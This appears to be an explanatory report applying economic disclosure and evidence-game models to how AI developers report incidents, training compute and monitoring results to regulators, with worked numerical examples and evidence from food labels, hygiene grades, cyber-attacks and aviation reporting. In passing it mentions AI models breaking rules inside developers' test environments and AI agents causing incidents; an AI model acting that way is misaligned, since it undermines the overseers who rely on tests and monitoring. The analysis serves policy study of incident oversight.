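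A company can also reveal later that it had evidence all along. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes a model in which investors sometimes learn bad news from another source. If managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. An AI company would likewise reveal that it had withheld evidence if it answered a press report with a detailed internal investigation dated two months earlier.

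Smith shows that if quality in the model follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of disclosure depends only on p. A developer with a better reputation for safety is therefore no more likely to disclose. The better reputation raises the quality that customers expect, which also raises the standard a result must meet before the developer wants to show it.

### When proof gives away secrets

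Verrecchia (1983) changed a different condition. In his model, everyone knows that the company has evidence, but disclosing it costs k. Suppose again that every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and let T be the quality below which a developer stays silent. Silent developers then have an average quality of T/2, so customers pay them T/2. A developer of quality T would receive T − k after disclosing. It is indifferent between disclosure and silence when T − k = T/2, so T = 2k.

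If the disclosure cost k is 0.3, developers with quality below 0.6 stay silent, which is 60% of them. If k falls to 0.05, only 10% stay silent, and if k is 0.5 or above, nobody discloses. A high cost can silence developers that could prove they are better than average, which never happens in Dye's model. Customers who understand this will judge silence less harshly when the cost is high, estimating a silent developer's quality at 0.3 when k is 0.3, compared with 0.05 when k is 0.05.

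For an AI developer, k is mostly the value of the secrets that a proof gives away. The full log of a training run could prove how much computation the run used, but it would also reveal the settings and schedule to rivals. The developer doesn't need to reveal those to answer a regulator's question about a legal threshold. If it could prove that the total was below 10^25 FLOP without sharing the log, k would be much smaller and its silence would look much more suspicious. A later section covers whether developers can produce such proofs.

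*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) cites a later finding by Verrecchia that, for a given disclosure cost, companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. An agreed method of counting training compute might therefore encourage disclosure even if it did nothing to protect secrets.

The model also gives a reason why developers might prefer that none of them disclose. Customers' estimates are right on average, so disclosure moves money from worse developers to better ones without raising the total, and the cost k is a pure loss to developers as a group. At k = 0.3, the 40% that disclose each lose 0.3, an average of 0.12 across all developers. Smith concludes that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, but will want to break that commitment once it has a good result. Disclosure may still benefit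 the rest of society, since one developer's secrets may help others make better products.

A common criticism of the model is that it assumes k is the same for every company. This assumption is a serious problem when applying the model to AI, because the most advanced developer probably has the most valuable secrets. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can take an action that harms the disclosing company, and is more likely to do so when the news is good. In some of its equilibria, companies disclose only middling results. An outsider who heard nothing would then not know whether the news was very bad or very good.

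*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies what happens when proving one fact also reveals others. For example, two countries might be bargaining over territory under the threat of war. A strong country would like to prove its strength to get a better deal. But if it has to open its military bases to do so, its rival may also discover a weak point and attack there. The strong country may therefore keep quiet, and its silence looks like that of a weak country.

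Their solution is conditional disclosure. A party reveals its information only if the other has committed to respond in a certain way, for example by not exploiting the weak point. They prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can produce efficient outcomes without a mediator. In their model, the parties are computer programs that can read each other's code, so each can see what the other has committed to do.

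Companies can't inspect a regulator's intentions in this way, but the law can partly replace the missing commitment. For example, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU's AI Act limit what officials may do with a developer's secrets. A promise from a rival would protect the developer much less, because the rival's engineers can't forget how another company trains its models once they have seen it, and nobody could easily show that they had used that knowledge.

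### Is a large training run good news or bad news?

More incidents usually make a developer look worse, and few companies want a reputation for losing control of their models. Whether a higher training compute total looks better or worse depends on the audience. A developer may want a regulator to think its total is low, because exceeding the legal threshold brings extra duties, and investors to think it is high, because more compute suggests a more capable model.

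A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken the unravelling argument. Suppose training compute lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Half of all developers care mainly about investors and want to look large, and half care mainly about regulation and want to look small. Outsiders can't tell which is which. Every developer can prove its total for free, and outsiders reason perfectly.

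A developer that wants to look large will hide its total if it is below what outsiders would guess from silence, and one that wants to look small will hide a total above that guess. Half of the developers stay silent. Outsiders learn nothing from this about how much compute those developers used, because the hidden totals together cover the whole scale evenly and the best guess about a silent developer is still 0.5, the same as before any developer could disclose.

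Real developers care about both audiences at once, and outsiders often have some idea which one a developer cares about more. If a start-up that is raising money refuses to discuss its scale, that scale is probably too small to impress investors. The calculation is an extreme case, but it shows that outsiders need to know a developer's motives before drawing conclusions from its silence.

Confidential reporting can make a developer's silence easier to interpret. If a developer reports its total training compute only to a regulator, investors don't see the figure, and the regulator can reasonably suspect that a developer refusing to report is over the threshold. A developer would still need evidence that it stayed below the threshold, which a log of one training run can't provide.

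Smith explains that a company's willingness to disclose good news also depends on how its rivals would react. Proof of a technical lead may discourage them, which gives the company a strong reason to publish it. News that a market is growing may attract them, which gives it a reason to stay silent. News of a very large training run could have either effect, since it might convince rivals that they can't catch up or that spending more on compute is worthwhile.

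Smith also summarises a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton, in which a company's good news might tempt a newcomer into its market. If entry is cheap, the newcomer will probably enter anyway, so the company discloses the news to please investors. If entry is expensive, the newcomer's decision may depend on what it learns, and the company may keep quiet. Training the most advanced AI systems is very expensive, so Darrough and Stoughton's model gives leading developers a reason to hide good news about their business from potential rivals.

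### Do people read silence as bad news?

The theory also assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory, where most other obstacles to disclosure could be removed.

In each round, one participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show it to a second participant, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the true number. Disclosure was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number. The theory predicts that senders will reveal every number except perhaps 1, and that receivers will guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

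Senders revealed almost all of the highest numbers, but some hid numbers in the middle of the range. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were right on average. Receivers guessed too high when they saw no number, so senders gained by hiding a middling one.

Jin and colleagues found that other possible causes, such as confusion about the rules or a wish to be generous to the sender, could not account for the errors receivers made after silence. They estimated the size of these effects from rounds in which the sender had revealed the number. Most receivers either allowed almost fully for the sender's motives or almost ignored them. More surprisingly, receivers were naive even though senders drawn from the same group were shrewd, and playing some rounds as a sender did not correct this.

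In the earlier example with quality between 0 and 1, suppose that half of the customers treat a silent developer as average and pay 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. If the developer cares about the average price, it will hide any quality below 1/3. The threshold is the same when all customers reason correctly but a quarter of developers lack evidence.

Receivers made fewer mistakes over time when they learned the true number immediately after every round, and senders eventually revealed all but the worst numbers. Receivers learned much more slowly when feedback was delayed or aggregate. When participants also kept the same role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

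Other experiments have produced results closer to the theory. Jin and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which receivers competed to buy an asset of unknown quality. Prices for assets with undisclosed quality did unravel. Jin and colleagues warn that auctions can introduce their own biases, but the contrast suggests that the results depend on the setting.

The public rarely finds out what a silent AI developer was hiding, so it has trouble learning how to interpret silence. Insurers and large investors have more practice at reading company disclosures and more money at stake, so they will probably penalize silence more than the public does. Even they will get little feedback if most hidden incidents stay hidden.

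### Food labels, hygiene grades and cyber-attacks

Evidence from real markets also shows that unravelling often stops early. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined supermarket sales data with label information to study salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. While labelling was voluntary, all the low-fat dressings carried a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not, as the theory predicts. But when labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the new labels should not have reduced sales. The fattiest dressings had apparently benefited from being hard to distinguish from less fatty unlabelled ones.

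Restaurant hygiene grades are a harder case for the theory. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced grades that restaurants could choose whether to disclose. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) found that only 58% of subsequent inspections led to a grade appearing online. Neither Dye's model nor Verrecchia's seems to explain so much silence. Customers had little reason to doubt that the grades existed, since the county produced them, and posting one revealed no trade secrets.

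Restaurants with worse hygiene results were generally less likely to disclose them. But among restaurants with an A, the cleanest disclosed less often than those that had barely earned the grade. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were countersignalling, which means staying silent to show that they didn't need to prove themselves. A leading AI developer might do the same with its training compute, since people already assume it trains very large models.

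Companies may also hold back good news for fear of setting a precedent. Jin and colleagues cite work by Grubb (2011) on this fear, which arises because a firm that discloses a good result this year will find it harder to explain its silence after a bad one. A developer that published the compute total of every model would face this problem as soon as it trained one it preferred not to discuss, and it could avoid the problem by refusing to publish any totals.

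However, Smith cites research on company earnings which found that managers forecast bad news more often than disclosure models can explain. In these models, managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they delay. AI developers may have similar reasons to admit incidents, so a voluntary report of bad news doesn't prove that they are hiding worse news.

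Cyber-attacks are the closest parallel to AI incidents. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that American listed companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones, even though they are supposed to disclose any attack that is material to investors.

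The comparison is imperfect because part of the larger fall may be a punishment for the concealment rather than a response to the attack itself. The study also can't include attacks that nobody outside the company discovered, so it probably understates how much companies withhold.

Amir and colleagues also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Investors may become suspicious because stolen customer data turns up for sale or a hacker boasts about the theft. When an AI model breaks a rule inside its developer's own test environment, outsiders may have no reason to suspect it, and the developer will feel much less pressure to disclose it.

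## What changes when a developer can prove only some facts?

Unravelling can fail when developers can't prove everything that is true of them, such as when a developer has had no incidents but can't prove it. Economists study this problem with evidence games. The main result about these games is that, under certain conditions, a regulator does no better by committing in advance to a schedule of rewards and penalties than by waiting to see what each developer discloses and responding sensibly.

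### How the game works

Hart and colleagues call the two parties an agent and a principal. With a developer and a regulator in these roles, the game has three steps:

1. Chance decides the developer's type, t, which is the set of evidence it holds. The regulator knows how common each type is, but not which type it is dealing with.
2. The developer shows all of its evidence or only some of it. L(t) is the set of types it can pass for by leaving things out.
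3. The regulator chooses a response x, such as a safety rating. Every developer wants x to be as high as possible. The regulator wants x to match v(t), the rating that a developer of type t deserves, and in the simplest version its loss is (x − v(t))².

Developers can't forge evidence. In the model, having more evidence doesn't mean a developer deserves a higher rating, because the evidence may be good or bad.

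A regulator that sets ratings after seeing the evidence does best by giving each developer the average rating deserved by all developers that show the same evidence. Alternatively, it can issue an advance rule, a binding announcement of the rating it will give for each kind of evidence and for silence. Economists call this commitment, and it is often valuable in other games because the other side adapts its behaviour to the announcement.

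### Does an advance rule help?

Suppose that half of all developers have no evidence about their safety and deserve an average rating of 60. Another quarter can prove that they deserve 90, and the remaining quarter could prove that they deserve 30. Hart and colleagues use these numbers for a professor negotiating a salary with a dean, but the same reasoning applies to developers.

If the regulator waits for the evidence, developers that deserve 90 prove it and receive 90. Those that deserve 30 stay silent and pass for developers without evidence. The regulator allows for this and rates silence at the average of the two silent groups:

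(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50

The regulator would like to separate the two silent groups. The table compares three rules set in advance, each of which gives 90 to developers that prove they deserve it.

| Rating for silence | Rating for proof of 30 | What developers that deserve 30 do | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 or less | Stay silent, or lose nothing by speaking | 150 |
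| 60 | 30 | Stay silent | 225 |
| 45 | 50 | Show their evidence | 212.5 |

The best of these rules gives the same ratings that the regulator would have chosen without a rule. Developers with bad evidence will disclose it only if the regulator rates it higher than silence. But the silent developers would then be the ones that deserve 60, so the regulator would be giving the better rating to the worse developers. Any such gap moves at least one group further from the rating it deserves.

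Hart and colleagues prove that the same is true of every evidence game that meets seven conditions:

- A developer can always show everything it has.
- If one type can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, the first can also pass for the third.
- A developer that would do equally well by showing everything does so.
- There is a tiny chance that a developer shows everything regardless of its interests, so the regulator takes unexpected evidence at face value.
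- Every developer wants the highest possible response, whatever its type.
- For any type or mix of types, the regulator has one ideal response and is less satisfied the further it moves from it in either direction.
- The regulator's satisfaction changes smoothly with the response.

Under these conditions, the game has a single equilibrium outcome, which is also the only outcome of the best advance rule. As in the example, if a developer of one type passes for another in equilibrium, the type it imitates must deserve a better rating, since nobody gains by pretending to be worse. An advance rule could stop the imitation only by rating the imitator higher than the type it imitates, even though the imitator deserves a lower rating. Hart and colleagues also show by counterexample that each of the seven conditions is needed.

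The third and fourth conditions, called "truth-leaning", exclude some implausible outcomes. Suppose a few developers have both a good test result and a bad one. The regulator might then suspect anyone who shows a good result of hiding a bad one, and developers that expect this suspicion would show nothing. This can be an equilibrium even when most developers with good results have no bad ones to hide. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) examines how well truth-leaning holds up under small disturbances to the game. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the regulator's best outcome in a different way, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one technical definition.

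Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences when a defendant refuses to provide information. A regulator that promised not to hold AI developers' silence against them would adopt the second rule in the table, and its error would rise from 150 to 225.

In *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, Osun and Ozbay tested a simple evidence game in the laboratory and found that setting a rule in advance did have value, contrary to the theorem's prediction. They attribute the difference to people's aversion to lying. It is hard to know how far this applies to companies, where lawyers may decide what to report.

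### Developers with zero, one or three incidents

Suppose a developer has had zero, one or three incidents, with equal probability. The regulator estimates the number, and every developer wants a low estimate. A developer can prove any of its incidents and leave out the rest.

If nobody reports anything, the regulator's estimate for each developer is (0 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 4/3 incidents. A developer with one incident would like to lower this to 1 by reporting it, but a developer with three incidents could file the same report. If the regulator thinks the report is equally likely to come from either of them, it estimates 2. The developer with one incident therefore does better by staying silent, and nobody reports.

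That outcome depends on the regulator's suspicion of a report it never expected to receive. Truth-leaning removes the suspicion, and the developer with one incident then reports it. The developer with three incidents responds by reporting just one of them a fifth of the time and staying silent otherwise. The regulator's estimates become:

- After a report of one incident: (1 + 1/5 × 3) / (1 + 1/5) = 4/3
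- After silence: (0 + 4/5 × 3) / (1 + 4/5) = 4/3

The regulator now receives reports of real incidents, which may be useful in themselves, but its estimate for every developer is still 4/3. Simply counting reports would mislead the regulator here, because it would rank the developer that hides three incidents as safer than the one that admits its only incident.

A rule set in advance can't improve these estimates. The developer with three incidents can file any report that the others can, so the regulator has to treat it at least as well as them. The developer with no incidents can report the least, so the regulator can't treat it better than the rest. These constraints prevent the regulator from rewarding better records, so the best it can do is treat all the developers alike.

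When evidence always helps the developer that holds it, every developer instead reveals all of it. A training log proves only that a developer used at least a certain amount of compute. Investors who admire scale can therefore expect to see complete logs, while a regulator worried about scale will learn much less.

### What a certified complete log adds

Suppose someone can certify that a developer's incident log is complete (a later section covers how this might work). The developer with no incidents shows its certified log, and the regulator's estimate for it falls to 0. Only the developers with one and three incidents now stay silent, so the regulator estimates (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 incidents for each. The developer with one incident then shows its log too, because doing so lowers its estimate from 2 to 1. That leaves only the developer with three incidents silent, so the regulator can infer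 its count.

The regulator's average squared error falls from 14/9, or about 1.6, to zero, even though the regulator has not changed any penalty or reward. Certification works because it gives the developer with no incidents evidence that the others can't copy, and unravelling then leads the others to disclose too. If the theorem is a fair guide, a regulator would gain more from improving the evidence that developers can show than from fine-tuning its response to the evidence they already have.

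The gain depends on how many developers can obtain a certificate. Suppose that only half can, for reasons that have nothing to do with their records. A developer that has had three incidents and could certify its log will then hide among those that can't. The regulator's estimate after silence is:

(1/2 × 4/3 + 1/6 × 3) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 7/4

The developer with three incidents still looks much better than it is. A developer with no incidents and no certificate is worse off than before, because the estimate for it has risen from 4/3 to 7/4. If nine in ten developers can obtain a certificate, the estimate for a silent developer rises to about 2.6. Developers can then hide much less by staying silent, but an honest developer without a certificate is judged even more harshly.

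### When the regulator can check only some facts

Regulators can also check facts themselves, but they rarely have the staff to check everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can verify only one of two facts. Suppose a developer has two scores between 0 and 1, one for the security of its models and one for the containment of its test environments. All combinations are equally likely, and the regulator wants to approve the developer if the scores add up to at least 1.

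If the regulator ignores what the developer says, it can do no better than to check one score and approve the developer if that score is at least 1/2. This rule is wrong a quarter of the time. If the regulator lets the developer choose which score to check and requires at least 2/3, it is wrong only a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

The bar has to be higher because the developer will present its better score. When that score is 2/3, the other lies between 0 and 2/3. The developer deserves approval only if the other score is at least 1/3, and the chance of that is one half. If the better score is below 2/3, the developer probably doesn't deserve approval. The regulator would therefore want to apply the 2/3 bar even if it had not committed to it beforehand.

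Random checks are sometimes better than any fixed standard. Suppose a developer should have at least two of three safeguards in place, and each is equally likely to be present or absent. The regulator asks the developer to name two that are present, then checks one of them at random, so the developer doesn't know in advance which claim will be checked. Only a developer with exactly one safeguard can deceive the regulator, and it succeeds half the time, so the regulator is wrong in 3/16 of cases. Without random checks, it would be wrong in at least 1/4.

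Some questions need more than one check. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a training log agrees with a data centre's electricity record, but can examine only one of them. If each record is equally likely to indicate a low, medium or high total, independently of the other, they agree a third of the time. Seeing one record doesn't help the regulator tell whether they agree, even if it picks the record at random. The best rule is to reject every developer, which is wrong a third of the time. A regulator that can check one of two facts never has to do worse than this. If a share δ of developers deserves approval, rejecting everyone is wrong with probability δ, and checking one fact at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these never exceeds 1/3.

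In other cases the developer chooses the evidence and the regulator has time only to read it. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006) gives an example that fits safety testing well. A model takes five tests and has an even chance of passing each. The regulator wants to approve the model if it passes at least three, but the developer can present only two results.

If the regulator accepts any two passes, a developer whose model passed exactly two tests will always win approval, wrongly, in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of results. The regulator can do better by dividing the five tests into a group of three and a group of two, and requiring two passes from the same group. A model that passed at least three tests must have passed two in the same group, so the regulator never rejects a model that deserves approval, and it wrongly approves only 4 of the 32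 combinations. No rule does better, even one that makes some decisions at random.

Glazer and Rubinstein find that, in both of their models, the best rule is one the regulator could still sensibly follow after hearing the developer's case. The regulator therefore doesn't need a law binding it to the rule, but it should still publish the rule because developers need to know which pairs of tests count.

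This depends on the regulator having only two responses, approval and rejection. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with three responses in which setting a rule in advance does help. In an AI version of this example, 40% of developers have a clean record and 60% have had an incident that they can prove or hide. The regulator can supervise a developer lightly, supervise it closely or suspend it, and developers prefer these in that order. The regulator gains 1 if it supervises a clean developer lightly or one with an incident closely, loses 1 if it does the reverse, and gets 0 if it suspends either.

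If the regulator decides after seeing what developers disclose, it can do no better on average than supervising everyone closely, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it commits in advance to suspending any developer that discloses no incident, developers with incidents will disclose them to avoid suspension, and its average gain rises to 0.6. But it then has to suspend the developers that had no incidents, even though it can infer this from their silence. It would want to relent, and if developers expected that, those with incidents would hide them again, so the rule works only if it is binding. The rule is also so unfair to developers without incidents that few legislatures would pass it.

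A regulator usually deals with several developers at once. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) covers a class of problems in which a principal, such as a regulator, faces several parties who hold evidence. It proves that the principal does not need to commit to a rule in advance or make random decisions. The proof uses the parties' behaviour in simple disclosure games, each between the principal and one party, to build an equilibrium that is as good for the principal as the best advance rule. The paper also shows that the same approach can explain certain models in which the principal pays to verify claims. This could help an agency decide which developers to inspect, if its problem belongs to the class the paper covers.

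### Where AI developers depart from the model

Few papers apply this theory to AI, and no published paper appears to model an evidence game between an AI developer and a regulator. The closest work is about markets. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can publicise favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks, and tests a market with such partial disclosure. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that, when many similar products compete, AI firms may gain more from seeming trustworthy than from giving users evidence they can check. Applying evidence games to incident reports therefore means using models built for other purposes, and several of their assumptions fit AI developers badly.

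The simpler example assumes that showing evidence affects a developer only through the regulator's response. An incident report may also reach customers, investors, rivals or someone planning to sue. Two developers with identical records may therefore make different choices because one has a large contract to protect and the other expects a journalist to report the incident anyway. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models companies that each know privately how much disclosure would harm or even benefit them. It finds that uncertainty about this effect can by itself lead companies to disclose bad news systematically. This may help explain why some developers volunteer incidents even though they would gain nothing by it in the simpler example. Confidential reporting would remove much of this complication.

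The theorem also requires that all developers want the highest possible response, regardless of the truth about them. Hart and colleagues give an example without this condition, in which a dean sets professors' salaries. Half of the professors have no evidence and deserve 60, and half could prove that they deserve 30. Those who deserve 30 want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because higher salaries bring duties they don't want. If the dean sets salaries after the professors choose whether to reveal evidence, everyone stays silent and receives 45. If the dean instead commits in advance to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, professors with bad evidence reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean is then wrong by 15 for half of the professors instead of all of them.

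A penalty for concealment can make AI developers' interests depend on the truth in a similar way, because only a developer that has hidden an incident has to worry that someone will discover it. Suppose a developer loses $1 million whenever the regulator learns of an incident, the regulator otherwise treats silence as a clean record, and one hidden incident in ten comes to light. A developer that hides an incident avoids the $1 million loss nine times out of ten, and the tenth time it bears that loss plus a fine. Hiding is profitable unless the fine exceeds $9 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. An advance rule is worth having in this case, because a regulator may see little point in imposing a very large fine once an old incident is over, and the threat will deter concealment only if it is already binding.

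The least realistic assumption may be that chance decides what evidence a developer holds, because developers choose whether to run tests, keep logs and investigate strange behaviour. In the example with ratings of 90, 60 and 30, a developer without evidence receives 50. If it can run a test in secret, it has an even chance of a result that raises its rating to 90, and it can hide a bad result and still receive 50. Its expected rating rises to 70, so it has good reason to run the test.

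In the example with incidents, the regulator's estimate is 4/3 whatever the developer finds. Monitoring costs money and can't improve the estimate, so a developer that cares only about its standing with the regulator has no reason to monitor. The theorem compares ways of responding to evidence that already exists. A rule set in advance also affects whether developers collect the evidence at all, so it may do much more good or harm than that comparison shows.

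## Does a duty to report discourage developers from looking?

A developer can report only what it knows, and it decides for itself how hard to look. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds that a disclosure law can therefore discourage testing. In its model, sellers can test their products before selling them, and they test and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary but not when the law obliges them to reveal what they find.

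In the ratings example from the previous section, a developer gained by testing in secret because it could hide a bad result. Suppose the law requires developers to disclose their results, and all of them obey. The regulator can conclude that a silent developer hasn't tested, and gives it the average rating of 60. A test would change that rating to 90 or 30 with equal probability, which also averages 60. A developer that cares only about its rating therefore won't pay for a test.

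Less testing isn't always a loss to society. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that can raise a thing's value from information that only reveals its value early. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that the case for this duty weakens when owners know more than buyers before investigating, as AI developers usually do. Monitoring an AI agent also has direct value, because a developer that spots a failure can fix it.

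*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that choose whether to pay to find out how harmful their products are. Under a duty to disclose, customers learn everything the firms find out, but firms find out less than they would if they could keep bad news to themselves. Either rule can be better for society. The choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because customers then don't need the information. That result is little help with AI incidents that hurt people who never bought the product or can't trace the harm to it.

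### How much would a developer monitor?

Suppose a developer's agents cause ten incidents a year, spread evenly over their activity. Finding an incident is worth $200,000 to the developer because it can then fix the fault. Monitoring a share m of the activity finds 10m incidents and costs $1 million × m², so each increase in coverage of the same size costs more than the last.

With no duty to report, the developer gains $2 million × m − $1 million × m². This is largest when m is 1, so the developer monitors everything and fixes ten faults without disclosing them.

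Now suppose the developer has to report every incident it finds, and each report costs it $150,000 in staff time, regulatory trouble and lost business. Finding an incident is then worth only $50,000, and the developer does best by monitoring a quarter of the activity. The regulator learns of 2.5 incidents a year instead of none, but 7.5 faults that the developer would have fixed go unfixed. If a report cost more than $200,000, the developer would stop monitoring.

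The example probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that missing an incident does the developer no harm. In reality, customers may complain, or the same fault may cause a worse incident. There is also some evidence that reporting duties can do good overall. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

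### When is it cheaper to report?

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer obeys the law. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, ask when a violator would choose to report itself. Let s be the penalty for an unreported violation that the authorities discover, p the chance that they discover it, and r the penalty for a violation that the offender reports. A violator that cares only about the average penalty reports if r is no more than p × s. If s is $1 million and the authorities discover 30% of unreported violations, such a developer will report only if the penalty for a reported violation is at most $300,000.

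The state can therefore charge those who report $300,000, or slightly less, and still deter violations just as well, because violators already expected to lose $300,000 on average. The state no longer has to investigate those who come forward, and a company that dislikes risk will prefer paying $300,000 for certain to a 30% chance of losing $1 million.

Lawsuits change this calculation. Suppose the developer would also lose $2 million in court once the incident became public, whoever revealed it. Staying silent then carries a 30% chance of losing $3 million, for an average cost of $900,000. A public report costs $2 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine, because the regulator can't waive what the developer owes to others. To make reporting worthwhile, the authorities would have to find two thirds of violations or raise the penalty for concealment to about $4.7 million.

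A regulator could make reporting cheaper for the developer by keeping the report secret and waiving the fine. The developer would then face lawsuits only if outsiders discovered the incident anyway. With the same 30% chance of discovery, reporting would cost it $600,000 on average, less than staying silent. But some victims would never see evidence that would have helped them in court.

### Should ignorance be an excuse?

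Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, but a developer that monitors very little may not know about its own incidents. The effect of a penalty then depends on whether ignorance is a defence. The table uses the earlier example of a developer with ten incidents a year, for which each report costs $150,000. It assumes that outsiders are equally likely to discover an incident whether or not the developer has found it.

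| Who pays the $1 million penalty | Chance that outsiders discover an unreported incident | Activity monitored | Incidents the developer finds | Incidents it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a developer that knew about the incident | 30% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Any developer that failed to report it | 30% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Any developer that failed to report it | 10% | 100% | 10 | 0 |

If a developer is penalised even for incidents it didn't know about, a missed incident costs it $300,000 on average, so it has good reason to find and report incidents. If outsiders discover only one in ten incidents, failing to report one costs just $100,000 on average. The developer still monitors everything so it can fix the faults, but it doesn't report them.

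Penalising ignorance also spares the regulator from proving what a company knew. But it can punish a careful developer for missing something nobody could reasonably have caught. A sensible compromise might be to accept ignorance as a defence only from developers that can show they looked.

Tougher enforcement doesn't solve the problem if ignorance remains a defence. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models an agency that inspects products and fines firms for concealing what they know. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces concealment but also makes firms search less. One reason is that it makes the public more confident in a firm when inspectors find nothing, even if the firm never looked. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy leaves some information concealed, and the best fine can be below the maximum even though a larger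 fine would require fewer inspections.

Compensation to buyers can also backfire. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that a seller may disclose less often when the damages for withholding information rise, or when the seller is more likely to be caught. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. In Dahm and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger fine always reduces selective reporting.

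### Requiring developers to look

Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information. But regulators know too little to do this well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not longer.

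A minimum monitoring duty for AI developers would have similar limits. If the developer in the example had to monitor 80% of its agents' activity, it would find eight incidents but end up about $300,000 a year worse off than at its preferred 25%. It would be tempted to comply cheaply, for instance by running automated monitors and employing too few people to read the alerts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already make it hard to balance sensitivity against the burden on staff. They propose monitoring guidelines because they find no standard requirements in the field.

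A regulator can more easily check that a monitoring system exists and that someone responds to its alerts than that no incident occurred. The EU's Code of Practice already partly takes this approach, since it covers incident tracking, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Periodic reports could also help if they state how much the developer monitored. When reports are due only after an incident, a developer that monitors less has a cleaner record. But if every developer has to report every three months, a regulator can compare the number of incidents with the amount of monitoring. A developer that finds ten incidents by monitoring everything then has the same estimated total as one that finds five by monitoring half. Monitoring less no longer makes a developer seem safer, although it still spares the developer the burden of reporting the incidents it misses.

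This approach works only if the monitored activity resembles the rest. A developer could monitor its routine customer-service agents and leave its most capable research agents unmonitored, so the regulator would need separate figures for different uses. The approach also doesn't stop a developer from leaving out incidents it found. Dahm and colleagues cite their earlier work on clinical trials, which showed that trial registries reveal whether a company searched for information but can't by themselves stop selective reporting.

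Periodic reports are also too slow for emergencies, so a regulator would still need incident reports. California already requires both, but its quarterly summaries wouldn't show how much a developer monitors unless the state also asked for that figure.

### What aviation offers people who report

Safe harbours are meant to make reporting less risky by limiting how authorities can use a report. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and others in American aviation have reported safety problems since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, gave NASA the job of running the system. NASA removes details that could identify the people involved and, with certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone.

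The FAA's rules also offer limited immunity. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years doesn't qualify. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty after reporting (r) is zero for most honest mistakes, so pilots have a good reason to report whenever the probability of being caught (p) is above zero.

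ASRS has received over two million reports, and Wei and Heim say it has revealed safety information unavailable elsewhere. But the reports can't show how often each problem occurs, because people choose whether to file them. A pilot who suspects an air traffic controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from immunity than one whose mistake went unseen, so the reports probably overrepresent mistakes that somebody else saw. Wei and Heim also cite research showing that fear of exposure persists even in anonymous systems, and that a lack of confidentiality may distort which types of incident people report.

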